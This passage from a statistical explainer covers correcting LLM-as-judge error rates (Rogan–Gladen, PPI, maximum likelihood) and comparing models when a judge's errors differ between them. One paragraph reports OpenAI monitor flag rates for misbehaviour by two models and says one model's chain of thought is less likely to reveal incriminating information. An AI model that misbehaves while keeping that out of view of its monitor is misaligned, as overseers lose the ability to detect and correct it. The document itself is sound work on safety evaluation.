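| A human and an AI reviewer | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is about 20%, so the correction hardly changes the share for pairs of AI models but almost halves the share for human pairs. The confidence interval for human pairs reaches zero despite nearly 20,000 verdicts, because the judge's specificity is estimated from only 94 labels.

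If every pair were independent, the delta formula would give an interval for AI models of about 16.8% to 25.0%. That is only about a percentage point narrower than the published interval, so clustering adds little to the width. The validation sample is the main source of uncertainty even here, and adding labelled dissimilar pairs would have improved precision more than adding papers.

The published intervals are probably still a little too narrow. The 164 validation pairs came from 32 papers, and some criticisms appear in more than one pair, but the binomial draws in step 3 treat the pairs as independent. Also resampling the validation pairs by paper would fix this. The first row of the table has a different problem, because the validation sample contains 85 pairs from two AI reviewers, 79 from an AI and a human, and none from two humans. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume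 the judge is equally accurate on human pairs. If its false-alarm rate on those pairs were 5% instead of 3.2%, the corrected share would be about 1.2% instead of 3.4%. Resampling can't detect this error because the sample has no human pairs.

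## Correcting by sensitivity and specificity or by predictive values

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts from the truth and uses the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs. A developer can also start from the verdict. Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer works out what share of the flagged ones and what share of the passed ones are harmful. These shares are the positive predictive value (PPV) and one minus the negative predictive value (1 − NPV). The developer then gives every verdict the matching share and averages over all of them:

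θ = p · PPV + (1 − p) · (1 − NPV)

In the running example, each of the 400 flags counts as 0.26 of a harmful output and each of the 9,600 passes as 0.0027, for a total of about 130 harmful outputs. This is the scaling-up step of Begg and Greenes's method without the conversion to sensitivity and specificity. The estimated harm rate is a weighted average of the shares of harmful outputs among flags and passes, so it can't be negative.

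### PPI and maximum likelihood

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's flag rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled outputs:

θ = p − (p_v − θ_v)

Here p_v is the judge's flag rate in the validation sample and θ_v is the share of that sample that experts called harmful. If the judge over-reports harm by 2.7 points on the labelled outputs, it probably over-reports by about as much on the rest.

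A tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

θ = θ_v + λ · (p − p_v)

This estimator starts from the rate the experts found in the outputs they labelled. It raises that rate if the judge flagged a larger share of the other outputs than of the labelled ones, and lowers it if the judge flagged a smaller share. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, the weight given to this adjustment, even if the judge is biased.

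Maximum likelihood looks for the θ, Se and Sp that together make all the observed counts most probable. Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the judge's hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes in the validation sample, and let F and U be its flags and passes on the outputs without labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write the log-likelihood as

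TP · log(θ · Se) + FN · log(θ · (1 − Se)) + FP · log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + TN · log((1 − θ) · Sp) + F · log(p) + U · log(1 − p)

where p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The labelled outputs carry information about all three unknowns, and the unlabelled ones only about p.

With a random validation sample, this fit gives the same estimate as correcting by predictive values. The chance that an output is both harmful and flagged equals both θ · Se and p · PPV, so the whole expression can be rewritten in terms of p, PPV and NPV. It is highest when these equal the observed shares. If the developer instead chooses how many harmful and harmless outputs to include, as with a bank of known cases, the labels carry no information about θ, and the fit gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

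An example shows how far the methods can differ. Suppose experts label 300 random outputs and the judge reads 10,000 others, flagging 4%. In the sample, the judge flags 15 outputs (5%), 3 of them harmful, and passes one harmful output. The sample has about three more false alarms than we would expect from a 4% flag rate.

| Method | λ in the running example | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
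|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 1.3% | 0.65 points |
| Predictive values, maximum likelihood, tuned PPI | 0.26 | 1.1% | 0.59 points |
| PPI | 1 | 0.3% | 1.04 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.30 | −0.1% | 1.34 points |

All of these methods are the tuned formula with different weights. The weight is 0 for expert labels alone, 1 for ordinary PPI, PPV + NPV − 1 for the predictive-value correction, and 1/J for Rogan–Gladen. In this sample the judge's flag rate was one percentage point higher than on the other outputs. Rogan–Gladen multiplies that difference by more than one, so three extra false alarms are enough to make the estimate negative. The predictive-value correction multiplies it by only 0.2 to 0.25.

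The standard errors are for repeated samples of 300 from the running example. They are only a rough guide because such a sample contains about four harmful outputs. About one sample in 50 would contain none, and the developer could not estimate sensitivity from it.

### Which method is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods for a validation sample that experts draw at random from the outputs the developer wants to measure. It proves that in large samples the predictive-value correction, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI have the same variance, and that no other well-behaved estimator can have a lower one without further assumptions. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest.

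The reason is that Rogan–Gladen uses the validation labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. In a random validation sample, the share of harmful outputs is also an estimate of the true rate, and Rogan–Gladen doesn't use it.

How much the judge helps depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels, ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. For a yes-or-no judge,

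ρ² = J · (PPV + NPV − 1)

Shen and colleagues show that the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate equals the variance from expert labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ²s, where s is the share of outputs that only the judge has read. In the running example, ρ² is 0.20 and the variance falls by about 19%, so 300 labels plus the judge's 10,000 verdicts give about the same precision as 370 labels alone. The gain is small because most of this judge's flags are false.

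Using the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs experts label helps more. If experts label about 80 flagged outputs and 220 passed ones, the predictive-value correction has a standard error of 0.39 points, because most of the harmful outputs are among those flagged.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also tests the methods in simulations. Each data set had 2,000 outputs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and 1%, 5% or 10% of outputs had human labels. Over 1,000 runs of each combination, the 90% intervals of all the corrected estimates contained the true rate about 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen's tended to contain it more often than that. The intervals from the predictive-value correction and tuned PPI were almost identical, and typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI.

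The paper also compared the methods on the Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4, where Rogan–Gladen's intervals were too wide to be useful. The votes covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values from 0.14 to 0.46. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits, each with 10% of the votes as the validation sample.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
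|---|---|
| Predictive values, maximum likelihood, tuned PPI | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The best methods gave intervals about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's, but the paper does not compare them with intervals from the human votes alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and for that many the usual formula for a proportion gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. So the judges do not seem to have added any precision here.

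In theory, a suitable λ never does worse than labels alone, but the developer has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, tuned PPI beats labels alone only when the correlation is high enough given the number of labels, and always does worse when the correlation is zero. With a J of 0.14 and 49 labels, a developer should expect no benefit.

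Tuned PPI is at least more stable than Rogan–Gladen when J is near 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the best λ approaches 0 as J does, so the estimate falls back on the expert labels, while Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J grows without limit. In the paper's experiment, two judges graded Gemma 3's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with J of only 0.09 and 0.18. Rogan–Gladen's intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Tuned PPI gave the most accurate estimates overall.

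Shen and colleagues try to improve on maximum likelihood by restricting Se and Sp to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. They tested the method on Jigsaw, a set of toxic comments, and on SafeRLHF, where the task was to estimate how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned PPI, which is roughly a 5% smaller typical error. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce.

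If the limits are wrong, they introduce a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues show that, as with Rogan–Gladen, an error in the false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. In the running example, fixing the false-alarm rate one point too high would lower the estimate by about 1.1 points, which is most of the true rate. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values of Se and Sp, but not intervals computed from the same labels as the estimate.

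### When expert labels alone are better

A developer who can pay for 300 expert labels might skip the judge and report the share the experts call harmful. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 0.65 points, against 1.57 for the Rogan–Gladen correction with 200 harmless and 100 harmful labels. For the correction to reach 0.65 points with the same two-to-one mix of labels and the same 10,000 verdicts, the developer would need nearly 2,000 labels, about 6.6 times as many.

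Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen does better than labels alone. They assume that the judge reads unlimited outputs, and that the validation labels come from a random sample. The correction has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) · Sp(1 − Sp) + θ · Se(1 − Se)] / J²

The left side is the variance of a single expert label, and the right side is the noise that the judge's errors add, magnified by dividing by J. The condition simplifies to ρ² ≥ 1/2, which means the verdicts have to explain at least half of the variance in the labels.

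If Se and Sp are both equal to q, the condition holds for true rates between

1/2 − √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)) and 1/2 + √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

The expression under the root is negative when q is below 0.854, so with such a judge the correction is never the better method, whatever the true rate. At q = 0.9, it is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 1%, q has to be at least about 0.99. The condition is hard to meet when harm is rare because the variance of the expert labels shrinks with θ, while the noise from false alarms does not.

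The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.20 and is far from meeting the condition. If its sensitivity stayed at 0.80, its specificity would have to rise from 0.97 to about 0.994. The true rate also matters a lot. On Gao's completions, 45% of which were harmful, the HarmBench classifier has a ρ² of about 0.66 and meets the condition comfortably. With the same error rates and a true rate of 1.3%, its ρ² would be 0.06.

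On Chatbot Arena, labels alone beat all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried, although the stronger judges came closer to meeting the condition. On AlpacaEval, which also compares pairs of answers, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when they estimated GPT-4's win rate. They conclude that the result depends on task difficulty as well as the judge. Neither benchmark involves a rare outcome, so the AlpacaEval result offers little reassurance to a developer who counts harms.

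### What must stay the same

So far the validation sample has come from the same outputs that the developer wants to measure. A developer who reuses old labels on a new batch relies on some property being the same in both, and the methods differ in which property that is. Lee and colleagues list these assumptions in a table. They also ran a simulation in which the true rate was 50% but the validation sample's rate varied from 25% to 75%, using the judge from their earlier simulations (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.90). The last two columns below show what each method would report on average, calculated from their settings.

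| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Validation rate 25% | Validation rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Nothing, but false alarms must equal misses | 40% | 40% |
| Expert labels alone | True rate | 25% | 75% |
| PPI | Judge's net bias, p − θ | 40% | 60% |
| Predictive values | PPV and NPV | 34% | 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Se and Sp | 50% | 50% |

In 10,000 runs with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels each, Lee and colleagues found that only Rogan–Gladen was unbiased when the true rate differed between the labeled data and the data being evaluated. Such a change in the true rate, with Se and Sp staying the same, is called label shift. Predictive values depend on the true rate, so corrections based on them are biased under label shift. Maximum likelihood and tuned PPI are also biased because they give essentially the same estimate.

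When the true rate changes, each method's error depends on its weight λ. The judge's flag rate changes by J times as much as the true rate, and each method multiplies that change by its λ. Rogan–Gladen therefore reports the whole change in the true rate, PPI reports a fraction J of it, and the predictive-value correction reports only a fraction ρ². Suppose the judge in the running example flags 10% of a later batch in which 9.1% of outputs are harmful. Rogan–Gladen would report 9.1% and PPI 7.3%. The old predictive values would give 2.8%, so the developer would see the harm rate roughly double when it had risen sevenfold. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) derives the bias of the predictive-value method under label shift and shows that it grows more slowly for more accurate classifiers.

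For the same reason, a developer can't take predictive values from a bank in which half the cases are harmful and apply them to the original batch. The judge's PPV in that bank would be 96% and its NPV 83%. Using those values, the developer would report a harm rate of about 20% for the batch, when the actual rate is 1.3%.

Setting λ to 1/J makes tuned PPI valid under label shift, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. The paper derives this for the case where the labels come from another model's outputs, which adds the problem that the judge may err differently on each model.

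Lee and colleagues say that every method except Rogan–Gladen requires the true rate to be the same in the expert-labelled set and the set being evaluated. This requirement is too strict for correction by predictive values. When experts label 400 flagged and 400 passed outputs, 13% of the sample is harmful, ten times the true rate, but the correction still works because the outputs were selected only by the judge's verdict.

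*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) stresses that Rogan–Gladen is valid only under label shift, and that most of the favourable tests it reviews used controlled settings with that kind of shift. Lee and colleagues' simulation also has it, because it holds Se and Sp fixed. Suppose the true rate in the running example stays at 1.3%, but the harmless outputs get slightly harder to judge and specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would report 2.6%, while the old predictive values would give 1.6%.

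Even under pure label shift, the predictive-value correction can be more accurate than Rogan–Gladen for a while, despite its bias. If it uses the 300 random labels and Rogan–Gladen uses the bank of 200 harmless and 100 harmful labels, the predictive-value estimate has the smaller typical error on a later batch until the true rate passes about 3%, because Rogan–Gladen's random error is so large. However, the predictive-value estimate's confidence interval would not reflect the bias, so the developer could report a narrow interval around the wrong number.

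When the flag rate jumps, a developer can use a few new expert labels to find out which assumption has failed. If the judge flags 10% of a new batch because harm has increased, about 73% of the flags should be right. If harm is still at 1.3% and false alarms have increased, only about 10% should be right. Labeling 50 flagged outputs is enough to distinguish the two cases, since experts would find about 36 harmful outputs in the first and 5 in the second. If experts also label some passed outputs from the new batch, the developer can estimate current predictive values without any assumption about the old labels.

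## Comparing models when the judge errs differently on each

Developers often use a judge to find out whether a new model fails less often than the previous one or a competitor's. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the difference between the two reported rates can have the right sign even when both rates are wrong. If its sensitivity or specificity varies between the models, the difference in rates can be entirely an artefact of the judge.

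### Equal error rates shrink the difference

If the judge has the same Se and Sp on models A and B, its false-alarm rate cancels out and the raw difference is J times the true one, as noted earlier:

p_B − p_A = J · (θ_B − θ_A)

Therefore, if a judge is better than guessing but imperfect, the apparent difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. Ratios can shrink much more. In the running example, halving the true harm rate lowered the apparent rate only from 4% to 3.5%.

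Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential when the error rates are the same in both groups, and differential when they differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) cites Irwin Bross's 1954 paper on misclassification in two-by-two tables as an early source on the problem.

Equal error rates would also reduce the labeling needed to compare models. Specificity cancels out of the numerator of the corrected difference, (p_B − p_A) / J, so an error in its estimate moves both corrected rates by nearly the same amount and has little effect on the difference. With the 200 harmless and 100 harmful labels used earlier, each model's corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The corrected difference has a standard error of only 0.4 points, by the variance formula in James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A developer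 could label one model's outputs once and reuse the estimates of Se and Sp for every later model. Fiedler notes that the analysis by Lee and colleagues encourages this reuse, because the correction needs only Se and Sp to stay the same.

### Unequal error rates create or reverse a difference

Suppose two models, A and B, each produce harmful outputs 5% of the time. The judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs from each model, but it passes 97% of A's harmless outputs and only 94% of B's.

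| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Apparent rate | 7.35% | 10.2% | 2.85 points |
| Corrected with A's Se and Sp | 5.0% | 8.28% | 3.28 points |
| Each corrected with its own Se and Sp | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |

B looks worse than A only because the judge raises more false alarms on it. If the developer has labels for A alone and uses them to correct both models' rates, the false gap widens from 2.85 to 3.28 points, because the correction divides the gap by A's J of 0.87. The extra false alarms can also hide an improvement. If B's true rate were 3%, the judge would report 8.5% for B, and B would still appear worse than A despite being safer.

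Crayton gives the general rule that the raw difference between two models' rates, minus the true difference, equals the judge's net bias on one model minus its net bias on the other. An accuracy figure pooled over both models can't show how the net bias differs between them.

Measuring a judge's accuracy separately on each system may not reveal that it errs differently on them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems on which exactly half of all jailbreak attempts succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports an attack success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore 0.90 and 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. Youden's J is 0.60 on both, so comparing J values would not reveal the difference either.

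When flag rates are low, a small difference in the judge's error rates can make two models with equal true rates look different. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even if both models misbehaved at the same rate, a gap of about 0.07 percentage points in specificity would be enough to produce this difference. A sensitivity of 0.42 on Astra and 0.90 on Sol would also produce it if every flag were correct. OpenAI published neither sensitivity, but it found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, which is a reason to suspect that the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra may well misbehave less than Sol, but the flag rates alone don't establish it.

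### The bias from shared validation data

Fiedler derived how far off a corrected rate is when the validation labels come from another model's outputs. Suppose the developer has labels for A and uses them to correct B. With large samples, B's corrected rate is

(p_B + Sp_A − 1) / J_A

The judge's true flag rate on B is p_B = θ_B · J_B + 1 − Sp_B. Putting this in and subtracting θ_B leaves the bias:

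bias = [θ_B · (J_B − J_A) − (Sp_B − Sp_A)] / J_A

In terms of Se and Sp, this is

bias = [θ_B · (Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ_B) · (Sp_B − Sp_A)] / J_A

A's own corrected rate has no such bias, so the full bias carries over into the difference between the models. In the example above, the first term is zero and the second is 0.95 · 0.03. Dividing by 0.87 gives the false difference of 3.28 points. When 1% of outputs are harmful, a one-point difference in specificity causes 99 times as much bias as a one-point difference in sensitivity.

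When both models share the same calibration data, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can widen the gap but cannot reverse it. If the judge has put the wrong model ahead, the correction puts that model further ahead.

Fiedler tested this in simulations with two models whose accuracies differ by five points and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity. In one set, the judge's J was always 0.05 higher on the second model, while the judge's overall quality varied. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate J, and more often at low J. In the other set, J was 0.3 on the first model and the gap in J between the models varied. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw difference and its intervals covered the true difference less often. With labels from both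 models, tuned PPI's coverage stayed close to nominal throughout.

The shared correction is less biased in these settings than it would be for a count of rare harms. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal on each model, being more accurate on one model raises both by the same amount, so the two terms of the bias formula partly cancel. At a true rate of 1%, the first term is too small to cancel much of the second.

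### Two subjects from MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the validation sample. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen, as a developer would with labels for an existing model but not for its challenger.

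The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model (twice as many) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
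| Tuned PPI, labels for each model (same total as shared) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Tuned PPI, labels for each model (twice as many) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but it appeared well behind in the raw verdicts. After the shared correction, it appeared 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero.

The cause is visible in the judge's error rates. Fiedler treats "correct" as the positive class, but with failure as the positive class, Mistral Large's sensitivity was similarly poor on both models, at 0.35 on Gemma 3 and 0.40 on Qwen. Its specificity was 0.75 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Qwen, so it rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Putting these rates into the bias formula gives an error of about 46 points in Gemma 3's corrected rate, and the actual error was 52.

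Fiedler doesn't investigate why the judge rejected so many of Gemma 3's correct answers. The other judge rejected exactly the same share, so the cause is probably in Gemma 3's responses. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right letter by poor reasoning. The judges saw only the reasoning, while the reference labels depended only on the letter, so rejecting a response for poor reasoning would count as a false alarm if the letter was correct.

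Tuned PPI got the direction right in biology but estimated the gap at three times its true size, and its intervals for Mistral Large exclude the true value. When J is low, the method relies mainly on the expert labels, and the estimates were nearly the same with either judge. The labelled third of the questions probably favoured Gemma 3 by chance.

In mathematics, the usual check would not have caught the problem. Fiedler proposes that developers compute J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. If the interval is far from zero, the models shouldn't share validation data. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13, a clear warning. In mathematics it was −0.12 with an interval of −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the J values were even closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. Yet with the shared correction, Gemma 3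 appeared to be behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included the true difference, which is practically zero.

Comparing only J values can hide a difference in specificity, the error that matters most. Mistral Large's specificity in mathematics was 0.887 on Gemma 3 and 0.947 on Qwen. The interval for that difference, −0.10 to −0.02, excludes zero, so a developer who checked specificity separately would have had a warning. Fiedler's formula accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction was wrong about Gemma 3, and he attributes the rest to noise in the estimates. With Gemma 4 31B, even the specificity interval just included zero (−0.087 to +0.005), so a developer who checked both J and specificity could still have been misled.

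Fiedler ran the same comparison on law and engineering questions, for eight combinations of subject and judge. The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw difference in all eight. Tuned PPI with the same number of labels was closer than the raw difference in six. In the other two, the raw difference was almost exactly right because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel. Mistral Large's raw verdicts on law questions, for example, put both models' accuracy about 39 points too high. Eight comparisons of the same two models are weak evidence of how often a shared correction fails in general. The true gaps were all under five points, so any difference in the judge's error rates between the models was likely to outweigh them. But developers often compare models this close.

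### What makes a judge's errors depend on the model

The most studied cause is self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured it in yes-or-no verdicts on tasks where a program can check the answer. When an output failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. A judge's sensitivity is therefore lower on its own failures. For example, a judge might miss 20% of other models' failures but 30% of its own. The extra misses would lower its own reported failure rate by four points if the true rate is 40%, but by only half a point if it is 5%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

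Researchers disagree about how much of judges' apparent self-preference is bias. A judge may favour its own answers because they are better or, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), because the question is too hard for it to tell which answer is right. That paper therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for answer quality and still finds a positive bias in the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. The bias was comparable to the 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it would matter mainly when two models are nearly tied.

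Hiding the author's name doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges that didn't know who had written an answer still ranked their own higher than a panel of other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges seem to favor a certain kind of text, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies response style and the judge's post-training data as two factors that influence the bias.

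Choosing a judge from another developer may help, since several of the studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own family. But family doesn't reliably predict the direction of the error. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen.

Refusal wording has a large effect on judges of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology and a refusal to the start of responses to 576 prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation, then asked 11 judges whether the original or the edited version was safer. The two versions were equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the one with the apology. Most of the other judges leaned the same way, while Command R leaned toward the original. In a more realistic test, where the judges compared two different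 models and the apology appeared in all of one model's responses, it shifted the win rate by 10 points or more for five judges.

All 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024 and compared pairs of outputs, whereas a judge that counts harms reads one output at a time. Newer judges may be misled less often. But models that say they can't help and then help anyway are common enough that developers should check for them, because a judge that counts the apology as a refusal will have low sensitivity only on those models.

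The evidence on length is weaker. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model rewrite responses to be longer with the same meaning, and win rates moved by less than 2.5 points with every judge. They suggest that earlier studies found larger effects because the longer responses in those studies also differed in quality. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding from the HarmBench paper that attack success rates fall as the target model writes more tokens, and they think the judge's error rates could plausibly vary with length. Both could be true, because lengthening a response without changing its meaning is different from generating more of it.

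A judge may also misclassify behaviour that is particular to one model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models. Judge errors can differ between jailbreak methods too. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may cause a model to hallucinate answers, which some judges count as successful attacks.

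A gap in ability between the judge and the judged model is probably the hardest cause to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for 70 others. Every judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and deflated that of stronger ones. Inflation happens because models often make the same mistakes, and a judge misses the failures it shares. When two models were both wrong on a question with three wrong options, they chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Deflation happens because the judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so a perfect model would score exactly the judge's own accuracy. The inflation was sometimes larger for models from the judge's own provider.

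This set-up is cruder than giving a judge a rubric, but the mechanism should carry over to any task the judge can't do well. It biases comparisons against the better model, so a developer who keeps the same judge for years would see progress appear to flatten as new models overtake the judge. A spectrum effect would push the other way. A better model's remaining failures are probably subtler and easier to miss, which would make it look better than it is.

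### Labels for each model

The direct remedy is to label outputs from both models and correct each model's rate using the judge's error rates on that model. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues call for reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system. The difficulty is the number of labels this requires.

Crayton shows the problem with having too few labels. The study compared prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. One follow-up prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider. The confidence prompt insisted that the thing existed and demanded an answer without hedging. An automatic scorer, which used rules and sent ambiguous cases to an AI judge, counted how often the model then made an unsupported claim. On a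 balanced sample of 288 responses across six prompt conditions, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between conditions, but with so few labels the variation could be chance.

On 300 matched questions, the scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of responses to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of responses to the confidence prompt, a difference of +0.113. Crayton corrected each rate with its own Se and Sp, estimated from 48 labelled responses per prompt. The corrected difference was +0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to +0.197. Reference labels for all 300 pairs gave a difference of +0.070, so the correction moved the estimate in the right direction but overshot, leaving it about as far from the reference as the raw difference. The Sp for the confidence prompt was estimated from 28 negative responses, 5 of them false alarms, and a few fewer false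 alarms would have changed the corrected difference substantially.

The reference labels in this study came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and Crayton stresses that they are not ground truth. A second model's labels differed from Mistral's in 4.75% of cases and gave a value of +0.107 for the same difference, close to the scorer's own figure. So the scorer may not have overstated this difference.

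The worked example shows how much labeling a developer would need for each model when measuring a rarer harm. Suppose the judge evaluates 10,000 outputs from each model and experts label 850 outputs per model. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the labeled outputs are 750 harmless and 100 harmful ones from a bank of known cases. For the last two methods in the table, they are a random sample. The true difference in harm rates is zero.

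| Method | Expert labels | Average difference reported | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0 | 2.9 points | 0.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, A's labels for both | 850 | 3.3 points | 0.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | 1,700 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Expert labels alone | 1,700 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Tuned PPI, labels for each model | 1,700 | 0 | 0.8 |

The shared correction has a small standard error but is biased. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model is unbiased, but here it is less precise than comparing the experts' counts without the judge. If the developer has to label every model, the correction loses its main advantage, and tuned PPI on a random sample is the better use of the labels. The 1,700 labels would take about 270 hours at the pace of the scientists in the AI-reviewer study.

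### Checking whether the error rates differ

A developer may prefer to check first whether one validation sample can be used for both models. Fiedler says that an interval for ΔJ containing zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing the data. The intervals are wide. With labels for about 430 mathematics questions from each model, the interval extended about 0.13 on either side of the estimate. The judge's errors could easily differ enough between the two models to reverse a close comparison even when the interval contains zero.

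For rare harms, it makes more sense to compare specificity directly, but this still takes many labels. With 200 harmless labels per model in the worked example, the interval for the difference in specificity would be about four points either side of the estimate, and the developer would usually miss the real gap of three points. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 750 per model. Crayton similarly finds that, for false-alarm rates of 20% to 30%, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 292 negative labels per condition.

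If the check finds a difference, or can't rule out one large enough to matter, the developer can put the judge's estimated Se and Sp on each model into the bias formula to see how much of the reported gap the judge's errors could explain. This is more informative than ΔJ because it weights the two kinds of error according to the model's failure rate.

### Paired items

Running both models on the same prompts makes every method more precise. Some prompts elicit failures from almost any model and others from almost none, and pairing removes that variation from the difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of the raw difference over n prompts is

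[D − (p_B − p_A)²] / n

where D is the share of prompts on which the judge flags one model's output and passes the other's. In the worked example, D would be about 16% if the verdicts on the two models were unrelated. If it were 10%, the standard error would fall by about a fifth. The bootstrap has to resample whole prompts to preserve this gain, as Fiedler does.

Crayton recommends having experts label both responses to the same items, then computing the difference between the responses twice, once from the scorer and once from the reference labels. The gap between the two results measures the judge's error in the comparison itself, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the two prompts above, the gap was +0.043, with an interval from +0.003 to +0.085. In a second comparison, which left out the false claim that the thing existed, the difference was +0.093 from the scorer and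 +0.023 from the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. In a third, the two were almost equal, at −0.163 and −0.167, so the same scorer was adequate for one comparison and misleading for another.

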